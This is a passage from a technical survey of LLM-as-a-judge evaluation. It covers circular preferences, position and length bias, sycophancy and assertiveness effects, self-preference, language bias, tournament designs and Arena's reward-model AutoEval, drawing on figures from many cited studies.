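Five texts can have at most five cycles, so the coefficient in the example is 0.8. A judge whose verdicts contain no cycles scores 1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes a different measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single order, with ties allowed.

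An evaluator can also estimate the cycle rate from a random sample of pairs. If the sample contains 40% of the pairs, it will include all three pairs for about 6% of the triples (0.4³), or around 260 triples for 30 texts. The sample has to be random, since the comparisons from a merge sort would always appear consistent.

Pokharel and colleagues tested three small judges on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. They found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same as they included more cases, whereas in a Bradley–Terry simulation it fell towards zero. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the full collection, so the expected share was the same at every size. The result supports estimating the share from a small sample, but it is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

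Of the three judges, Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, and Qwen2.5-7B had the most on three of them. Yet Qwen produced the most similar rankings when the researchers repeated the whole procedure with new samples of pairs. A low cycle rate therefore does not guarantee a reproducible ranking. If the verdicts are consistent but the ranking keeps changing, the evaluator probably needs more comparisons.

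### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the problem on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed model. They took groups of three models and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the models' answers to each instruction in pairs. They showed the judges every pair four times, twice in each order, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

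GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were not transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.4% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9%, with no clear relation to how close the models were.

Most of these violations were not full cycles. Xu and colleagues treated an average preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted a violation when a judge preferred A to B and B to C but tied A with C. Without ties, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, no longer had a much higher violation rate. Its rates were between 0.25% and 2.0%, and GPT-4-Turbo's were between 0.25% and 2.9%.

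This happened because GPT-3.5-Turbo often favoured an answer for its position. When such a judge sees each pair in both orders, its preferences average out to nearly 0.5 and become ties. Its low rate of full cycles doesn't show good judgement, since even a judge that always picked the longer text would be perfectly transitive.

Position bias also caused most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. On 217 instructions, its preferences among the three closely matched models all stayed the same after the order swap, and only one of these instructions had a violation. The remaining instructions had 67. Close pairs are harder to judge even without position bias, so it may not have caused every violation, but it is the first thing to check. Xu and colleagues found that averaging both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random.

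Changing the prompt helped less. Adding a checklist of requirements for each instruction reduced total violations from 68 to 64. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason first made its verdicts less sensitive to position but increased violations to 153. Reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme, so it may turn a slight preference in the wrong direction into a firm one.

Measurements on other tasks vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The newer judges did worse than the older one, so a more recent model is not necessarily more consistent.

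A low average rate of cycles can also hide high rates for particular texts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 SummEval articles. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one. For one article, Mistral Small 3.1's verdicts were circular in 30.4% of triples, more than random choice would produce on average. An evaluator who wants to rank the summaries of each article should therefore check each one for cycles.

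Gupta and Kumar also tried repairing the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking of the eight systems closer to the human one for one judge, moved it further away for another, and made no difference for the other two. In each change, only two systems swapped places. Cycles are more useful for identifying texts that are hard to judge than for correcting the rankings.

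### The risk of a fixed baseline

Evaluators who rank whole systems often make fewer model calls by comparing each system with the same baseline. Twenty systems then need 19 pairings instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. Like sorting, this relies on transitivity, since the evaluator infers how A and B compare from how each did against the baseline.

Suppose model A beats the baseline on 60% of prompts and model B beats it on 55%, but B beats A on 52% when the judge compares them directly. A ranks first on the leaderboard because it does better against this baseline. B might rank first against another baseline.

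Xu and colleagues checked this with 20 models and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Averaging over all the instructions removed every cycle in which model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. This result depended partly on the repeated calls. With just one call in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen.

Even without full cycles, the win rates were not exactly consistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of those comparisons.

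Gaps of this size can reorder a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only four models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of models kept their place between any two rankings. Sampling error probably explains some of these changes, since models of nearly equal strength trade places easily. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who publishes a ranking from one baseline should not read much into a difference of one or two places.

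A baseline can also be too weak or too strong to be useful. If two systems are 100 Elo points apart and the baseline is as strong as the weaker one, their expected win rates against it are 50% and 64%. Against a baseline 800 points below the weaker system, the rates would be 99.0% and 99.4%, and the evaluator would need thousands of prompts to tell the systems apart. A fixed baseline works best when the question is about the baseline itself, such as whether to replace it.

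### Round robins and Swiss matching

Xu and colleagues instead recommend comparing every model with every other in a round robin, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results. No single opponent then has much influence on a model's rating.

They compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, switching from AlpacaEval's fixed baseline to the round robin raised Spearman's rho from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall's tau from 82.1% to 86.3%. Without the correction, rho rose from 81.4% to 85.4%, so correcting for length improved rho more than changing the tournament did.

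The published ranks show that just two of the 20 models account for nearly all of the 1.4-point gain. AlpacaEval placed Qwen1.5-72B-Chat seventh and Yi-large-preview third. The round robin moved them to ninth and fourth, closer to their Chatbot Arena ranks of 11th and sixth. Both methods placed Llama 3.1 405B sixth, although Chatbot Arena's human voters had it second. Adding opponents cannot correct a judge's preference for or against a model if the judge shows it whichever opponent the model faces.

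The round robin required ten times as many pairings as the fixed baseline. To reduce the number, Xu and colleagues borrowed from Swiss tournaments in chess, where players meet opponents with similar results. Their method, SWIM, first compares a new model with a randomly chosen opponent on every instruction. It then estimates the new model's strength with a Bradley–Terry fit and compares it with the model closest to that estimate. It repeats these two steps until the new model has been compared enough times.

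The number of opponents a new model faces grows with the logarithm of the number of models already ranked. A model added to a list of 20 faces five opponents instead of 20. Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings instead of 190, and ranking 100 takes 567 instead of 4,950. In 2,000 trials with random subsets of the models, SWIM's rankings matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the full round robin's did.

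SWIM saves about as many comparisons as sorting, but it tolerates errors better. In a merge sort, a loss puts a text permanently below its opponent. In SWIM, a loss lowers a model's estimated strength, and later results can raise it again. Swiss matching is therefore the better choice for ranking systems when a full round robin would require too many comparisons.

### Mistakes or competing criteria

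A cycle does not have to be a mistake. Suppose three answers rank differently on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

A is better than B on accuracy and completeness, B is better than C on accuracy and clarity, and C is better than A on clarity and completeness. A judge that always chose the answer that is better on most criteria would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each criterion ranks the three answers consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in voting in 1785.

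*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such cycles in benchmark results that involved no judge. It measured language models on exam questions, using metrics such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and compared the models by a vote among three measurements at a time. Cycles were common once accuracy and efficiency were combined. The criterion was easy to meet, since a subject counted as cyclic if any group of three produced a cycle, but the result shows that cycles can arise even when every measurement is correct.

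Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether language models' own preferences work this way. They asked seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, to choose between jokes, between people to sacrifice in a road accident, between cities by population, and between isotopes by half-life. They showed the models each pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

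If a model had one score for each item and its inconsistencies were only random noise, then whenever A beat B and B beat C, each at least half the time, A's win rate against C would be at least the larger of those two rates. In nearly all tests, the models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which assumes that each answer comes from one of up to five separate rankings, chosen at random. In most cases the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. Its largest gains were on the accident dilemmas and the half-lives.

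The extra rankings did not always represent different values, however. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Population is a single criterion with a correct answer, so this was a persistent mistake about one city. The number of rankings also varied by task, with Gemma 4 31B needing only one for the accident dilemmas and both factual tasks, but about three for jokes. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related items could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence of separate rankings inside the models.

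None of these tasks involved judging another model's answers, so the results only suggest what might happen with an LLM judge. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) makes a similar point about search, where a document can be relevant to a complicated query in several valid ways.

Asking about one criterion at a time removes one source of cycles, but Gupta and Kumar's judges still produced them when each comparison covered a single criterion. When comparing summaries for fluency, Llama 3.1 70B produced at least one cycle for two-thirds of the articles, probably because nearly all the summaries were fluent and it had to choose between texts of equal quality.

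Allowing ties avoids forcing such choices, but it creates another kind of contradiction. A judge may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still notice that A is better than C. People do the same when several small differences add up to a visible one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that most of their judges' contradictions were of this type. They reduced the contradictions by combining the judge's probabilities from both orders of each pair before picking a verdict. With Llama 3.1 70B, the contradiction rate fell from 15.2% to 4.4%, and agreement with the human-checked verdicts also improved.

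An evaluator who finds a cycle that matters, such as one among the three leading systems, can repeat those comparisons in both orders and on more prompts. If the cycle disappears, noise or position bias probably caused it. If it persists, the evaluator can then ask about each criterion separately. When every criterion gives a clear order, the systems have different strengths, and the evaluator has to decide which criterion matters most.

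### What one score per text does to a cycle

A reward model's scores cannot represent circular preferences, so if its training data contain a cycle, the model has to average the conflicting judgements. Suppose labellers compare three answers, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B eight times, B beats C seven times, and C beats A six times.

| Pair | Observed result | Bradley–Terry prediction |
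|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 80% | A wins 60% |
| B against C | B wins 70% | B wins 50% |
| A against C | A wins 40% | A wins 60% |

A has 12 wins, and B and C have nine each, so the best fit ranks A first and gives B and C the same score. It predicts the wrong winner between A and C and no difference between B and C, although the labellers clearly preferred one of them. If all three results had been equally lopsided, the three scores would have been identical, as they would be if the labellers had no preferences.

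The ratings from a round robin have the same limitation because they come from the same formula, but the evaluator can at least compare the predictions with the observed win rates and see where they fail. RLHF developers usually cannot, because their data rarely include all three pairs among three answers. Even when InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers, the pairs from each ranking could not form a cycle, so the data would not show any cycles that people might have produced in separate comparisons.

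Cycles are easier to find when an LLM produces the training labels, because it can compare every pair. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this in *ELSPR* to clean the training data for a small judge. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 models in both orders, and treated contradictory verdicts as ties. They then looked for groups of answers linked in a circle, ranked the answers in each group by number of wins, and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with that ranking. This removed about 20% of the data.

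The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B once on the full data and once on the cleaned data. On answers from seven other models, the share of answers caught in a circular group was 64.3% with the full data and 50.5% with the cleaned data. These figures are far higher than Xu and colleagues' because they count answers instead of triples, and because a few ties can link many answers. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the improvement came from the choice of which verdicts to discard.

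Agreement with human annotators rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. The large model that supplied the labels reached 68.9%, even though 68% of the answers it compared were in circular groups. Most of the small judge's disagreements with people evidently had some cause other than circular preferences.

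## Irrelevant features that decide a comparison

Suppose an evaluator asks an LLM judge which of two answers better follows a set of formatting instructions, and both answers follow all of them. The correct verdict is a tie, but many judges will pick whichever answer sounds more confident. Confidence here is a distractor feature, a trait that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but still sways the judge. Length, flattery and the language of an answer can have the same effect. In several experiments, these features swayed judges more when they compared two texts than when they scored each text separately.

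### How a small difference becomes a verdict

An irrelevant feature can decide a comparison even when its effect is too small to change a score. For example, a judge might rate two answers 6 out of 7 for following instructions, except that a confident tone raises its impression of one of them to 6.2. If the judge scores in whole numbers, both answers get a 6 and the tone has no effect. But if it has to pick the better answer, the 0.2 is the only difference between them, so it picks the confident one.

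*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) suggests that comparing may also change what the judge attends to. It gives the example of an interviewer who must choose between two engineers and picks the more fluent speaker, although the other has stronger technical skills. It cites psychological research from the 1970s in which people who compared options directly often relied on superficial features instead of examining each option thoroughly.

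An analogy with people is weak evidence about language models, but Jeong and colleagues also examined judges' mistakes. They asked a judge to describe the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws in the answer it then chose.

### What happened when the losing answer changed its tone

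*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. It covers three distractor features: assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive politeness). The judges were two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and two large ones, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They compared each pair of answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and separately rated each answer from 1 to 7.

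The IFEval-TweakSet dataset has 400 prompts, each combining an open question with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them in assertive, wordy and sycophantic versions that still did. The judges were told to consider only the formatting and to ignore length.

The other dataset was MT-Bench, which has open-ended answers that a program can't check. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to add one distractor feature, and asked the judge again. If the rewritten answer won, they counted a flip. The rewriting model had to keep the factual claims unchanged, even wrong ones. In one conversation, an assistant had calculated that 15 people boarded a bus, when the correct number was 38. The assertive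 version read, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

The table shows the share of MT-Bench preferences that flipped, averaged over the three features, and the share of equal-quality IFEval-TweakSet pairs that each judge treated as equal.

| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring | Ties when comparing | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
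| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, a distractor feature flipped about 35% of pairwise comparisons and 9% of score-based preferences. All three features had almost the same average effect, and large judges were no less susceptible than small ones.

Offering judges a tie is not enough. A tie was the right verdict on every one of these pairs, but the judges almost never gave it. Yagubyan found that two OpenAI models also kept picking winners, even though their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. But those answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scale left little room to show a difference.

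The flips may also overstate the effect of tone. A model that rewrites an answer to change its tone can also make it clearer, and a reader might reasonably prefer a more confident style on MT-Bench's general questions. Rewriting the losing answers without changing their tone would show how many flips come from rewriting alone.

### Whether scoring is robust or just insensitive

A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never be swayed by tone, but it would be useless. Frequent equal scores are reassuring only if the judge also gives different scores to answers that differ in quality.

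Tripathi and colleagues tested this with answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. Both large judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared or scored. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed in scoring. The scores still reflected the broken instructions, which is good evidence that scoring was not simply insensitive to differences between the answers. The result may not extend to subtler faults, such as a weak argument, because a broken formatting rule is clear-cut.

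In ordinary use, scoring seems to miss differences that people notice. Jeong and colleagues tested judges on 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks good, and on 1,131 human judgements of ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels.

| Judge | Adversarial, comparing | Adversarial, scoring | Ordinary, comparing | Ordinary, scoring |
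|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.1% | 52.4% | 60.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 82.8% | 67.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 87.8% | 69.4% | 52.3% |

Scoring did better than comparing on every adversarial test but worse on every ordinary one. Its poor results on ordinary pairs are probably due in part to whole-number scores, which often tie when people have a preference. On the adversarial pairs, the researchers averaged each score over the judge's probabilities, so a small bias would not be lost to rounding. Scoring still did better there, which suggests that comparing distracts judges rather than just revealing differences that a coarse scale would hide.

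The strongest judge gained the least from scoring on adversarial pairs, only two percentage points. Tripathi and colleagues tested only open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and defined only one criterion, instruction following, so the 35% figure won't necessarily hold for every judge. They excluded GPT models because these had written or edited the texts, showed strong position bias and did not expose the probabilities the method needed.

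Jeong and colleagues also tried a hybrid called PREPAIR. The judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both assessments before comparing the answers. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little on either kind of pair. Each text needs only one assessment, however many pairs it appears in, so ranking 16 summaries takes 16 extra calls.

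### The same preferences in RLHF

Human labellers have similar weaknesses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer the same kinds of request in cautious and authoritative tones. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers found more factual errors in a sample of the answers than the crowdworkers did, and the gap was larger when the answer sounded assertive.

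Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). This doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher ratings, because better answers may sound more confident. But these labellers were rating on a scale, so scoring doesn't fully protect people from a distractor feature either.

RLHF can amplify a slight preference for an irrelevant feature such as length. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer answer's reward is then only 0.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 55/45). But reinforcement learning maximises reward, so it will push the model towards longer answers for as long as they bring even a small gain, limited mainly by the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

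In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length. Training on human preferences between answers to general questions lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. For a dataset of conversations, 27% remained, and for technical questions, 53% did.

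They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. LLM judges picked the winners and may have favoured length themselves. But length alone cannot explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts than the length-trained model wrote, but won only 48% of comparisons. The length-trained model had apparently also learned to be more descriptive.

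More recent evidence links the labels, the reward models and the judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model add one of these traits to an answer, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both texts in each pair, any improvement from rewriting alone was less likely to skew the comparison.

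Across the five traits, models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs. Even the strong commercial judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The reward models' training data contained some of the same preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was labelled better 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was labelled better 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with one reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model scores each answer separately, but this does not remove a preference the model has already learned. Its scores are also so finely graded that two answers almost never tie, so a tiny difference can decide the winner.

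### Correcting a win rate for length

Length is the easiest distractor feature to measure, and evaluators have a standard correction for it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues developed it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) for AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. It estimates what a system's win rate against the fixed baseline would be if both sets of answers had the same length.

They fit a regression that splits the judge's preference into three parts. Written with log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, it is

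log-odds of winning = system effect + c × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction effect

The system effect is how much better or worse the system is than the baseline overall. The instruction effect accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient c measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length counts only a little more than a large one. The regression can estimate c because a system's answers are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others.

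Suppose a system has an effect of −0.2 and the length coefficient c is 0.8. If its answer to an instruction of average difficulty is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length adds 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61 to the log-odds.

log-odds with length = −0.2 + 0.61 = 0.41, a 60% chance of winning

log-odds without length = −0.2, a 45% chance of winning

The length-controlled win rate is the average of the probabilities that result from removing the length term for every instruction. In this example, a system that seemed better than the baseline turns out to be slightly worse.

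The length correction made AlpacaEval much harder to influence with a prompt. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers gained 20 places, while three open models with long answers lost eight places each.

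Correcting for length can create a new way to inflate the win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that did well and were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, so the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%, although the raw rate was 3.7%. Limiting the size of c reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

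### What a length correction may wrongly remove

An answer can be better because it is longer. If one answer lists three side effects of a medicine and another correctly lists six, the second needs more words, and a patient has good reason to prefer it. The regression cannot distinguish useful extra words from padding, so it removes some of the credit for both.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separate the amount of information in an answer from other qualities, such as correctness and consistency. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times, the longer versions won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, so the judge wasn't rewarding length itself. Answers with more detail did win more often. The researchers' measure of information grew with length, which suggests that much of the judge's apparent preference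 for long answers is a preference for the information in them.

Instead of using regression to adjust for length, an evaluator can compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. The evaluator then doesn't have to estimate what the judge would have preferred at another length. But a system still gets no credit for saying more than its rivals, or for saying the same thing in fewer words.

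An evaluator who cares about what users receive should report both the raw and the length-corrected win rates. If they differ widely, the evaluator should read some of the long answers to see what the extra words contain. The correction may matter less with newer judges, since Norman and colleagues' 2026 audit of 21 models found almost no preference for length.

### Judges that assess their own answers

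If a judge often prefers its own answers, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. The win rate alone cannot distinguish the two, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the scores a judge gives its own answers with trusted judgements of the same answers, and treat the excess as bias.

That still leaves a problem, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to solve. A model that got a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge answers to it. It may vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion, and might have voted for anyone else's wrong answer just as readily. They therefore had each judge compare a better answer with its own inferior one, and then with an inferior answer from another model:

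self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

On questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers a 42.7% chance, a self-preference of 19.3 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and others' 35.2%, so almost all of its apparent bias came from its difficulty with the questions.

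The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control. Only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant, and on average the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias. That average can mislead because it includes judges whose bias fell by more than 100%, meaning they ended up favouring the other model's wrong answers. Among the findings that stayed significant, the remaining self-preference ranged from about 1 to 23 percentage points, which is enough to matter in a close ranking. The labels for open-ended tasks also came from other language models, which may be biased too.

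Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that LLM judges can be biased for or against their own answers. They tested 20 newer models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored nearly equally. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for an arbitrarily chosen answer when it judged two other models. The difference, 0.307, was the largest in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, meaning that it tended to choose its rivals' answers.

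Quality can still differ when scores are nearly equal. The subtraction also doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing, because the result would be the same if LongCat favoured a certain style and also wrote in it. This distinction hardly matters for a ranking, since the model gains an advantage either way. Yang and colleagues had the most affected models compare the answers on five qualities, one at a time, and took the majority result. This reduced the models' bias by an average of 31.5%.

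Self-preference can change a win rate without changing how systems rank. When Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five systems, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did, and all three judges ranked the five systems the same way. Even a judge from another developer can favour models trained on related data.

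### Answers in different languages

Translation allows an unusually clean test of an irrelevant feature, because the language can change while the content stays the same. *Fairness or Fluency?* used exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. Judges were told to ignore the language and choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one of which was in English.

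If a judge ignored language, it would be equally accurate whether the correct or the incorrect answer was in English. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when the correct answer is in Swahili. The 20-point difference measures its preference for English. When the question was in English, most of the seven judges preferred English answers. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B, a model designed for many languages, almost always preferred English answers, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always preferred answers in the language of the question.

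The researchers also checked whether judges simply prefer text they find predictable. Predictability correlated only modestly with their preferences, at about 0.3 to 0.4 in absolute value. The language of the answers explained some of the remaining variation, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

Keeping both answers in the same language removes this bias, but judges are still more reliable in some languages than in others. In such comparisons, they were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were wider in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

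The language of a response is sometimes relevant. A customer who asks a question in Swahili usually needs an answer in Swahili, so a judge can reasonably reward this. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether language counts and state the decision in the prompt.

### Raising a rank through style

A ranking combines many verdicts, so a preference that affects only a minority of them can still change a system's position substantially. Suppose a system wins 40% of its comparisons. If a more assertive tone turned 35% of its losses into wins and reversed none of its wins, its win rate would rise to 61%. Against an average opponent, it would gain about 148 Elo points. If only 9% of its losses flipped, as with score-based preferences, its win rate would rise to 45% and it would gain about 38 points. For comparison, 96 points separated first place from eighth on GDPval-AA.

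In a small test, Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models in MT-Bench with Elo ratings, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked all six again. Those three models, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, climbed considerably when the ratings came from pairwise comparisons, but moved much less when the ratings came from scores.

However, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was among the three lowest in the score-based ranking. A ranking can resist manipulation and still be wrong, so stability alone is not enough reason to choose scoring.

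Developers can get such gains without rewriting answers afterwards. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 50% to 70%. Some of that may be real improvement, since the prompt asked for more information. But the model was the same, and a reader of the leaderboard could easily mistake the 20-point gain for a difference in ability.

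Collecting more verdicts does not remove a judge's preference for style, but an evaluator can measure its effect. The evaluator enters one system twice, once with its original answers and once with versions that a language model has made longer or more assertive without changing the content. The gap between the two ratings shows how much style alone affects that judge's verdicts. If one real system leads another by a similar amount, style could also explain that lead.

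## Training the evaluator on preference data

Most of the judges described so far are general-purpose models steered with a prompt. An evaluator with enough preference pairs can instead train a model to judge, so that people's past choices shape its verdicts directly. This approach borrows more from RLHF than any other form of evaluation. It also brings a new risk, because the systems under test may have been trained on the same preference data.

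### A model that scores or a model that explains

The simpler design is a reward model trained on preference pairs, as in RLHF. It scores each response separately, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted preference.

The alternative is a generative judge, a language model that writes its reasoning before its verdict. Its training examples also need a criterion and written reasoning that ends in the right verdict. People who vote for one of two answers rarely explain why, so developers often have another language model write the reasoning.

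| | Reward model | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | Prompt, two responses, preferred response | The same, plus a criterion and written reasoning |
| What it reads | One response at a time | Usually both responses and the criterion |
| What it returns | A number with no fixed meaning | An explanation and a verdict |
| Changing the criterion | Needs new labels and new training | Needs a new prompt, if training covered varied criteria |
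| Effect of the order of responses | None | Possible |

A reward model works well when there are a great many votes on one stable question, such as which answer users like better. A generative judge is more practical when the criteria vary or someone has to check the reasons for its judgments.

### Arena's automatic scores

Arena, the company behind the voting site once called Chatbot Arena, launched AutoEval, a reward-model evaluator, on July 30, 2026 (Arena, 2026). According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new model needs at least 1,000 human votes before it joins the leaderboard. Collecting them can take days, while AutoEval gives the model a provisional score in under an hour.

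Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes. To rate a new model, it samples real prompts from the site, each with another model's existing response, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both responses and converts the difference into a soft win, the probability that a voter would prefer the new model's response. Arena then combines these soft wins with the human votes on all the other models and calculates the ranking as usual. The reward model therefore replaces only the new model's missing votes, and the older models' positions still depend mainly on human votes.

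Arena's text reward model predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models used as judges. That advantage is plausible, since the reward model had learned from the same population of voters it was predicting.

Arena tested the whole procedure by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate every model released later, so the reward model cannot have learned from votes on the models in the test. The rank correlation between its scores and those from live votes was above 0.98, and most of its scores fell within the live scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the two were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning just 52% of votes.

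### What the correlation shows about an unusual model

A high rank correlation is easier to reach when the models differ widely in strength. AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rates matched Chatbot Arena's ranking about as closely, although they came from an ordinary LLM judge.

The correlation also reveals little about any single model. Suppose an evaluator ranks 40 models perfectly except for one, which it puts 14 places too high. The 14 models below it each drop one place, and Spearman's rho is still

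1 − 6 × (14² + 14 × 1²) / (40 × (40² − 1)) = 0.980

AutoEval never ranked a model above one that was more than 15 points better in Arena's head-to-head results, which limits how serious such a mistake could have been. But this applies only to the models tested, and most new releases write much like their predecessors.

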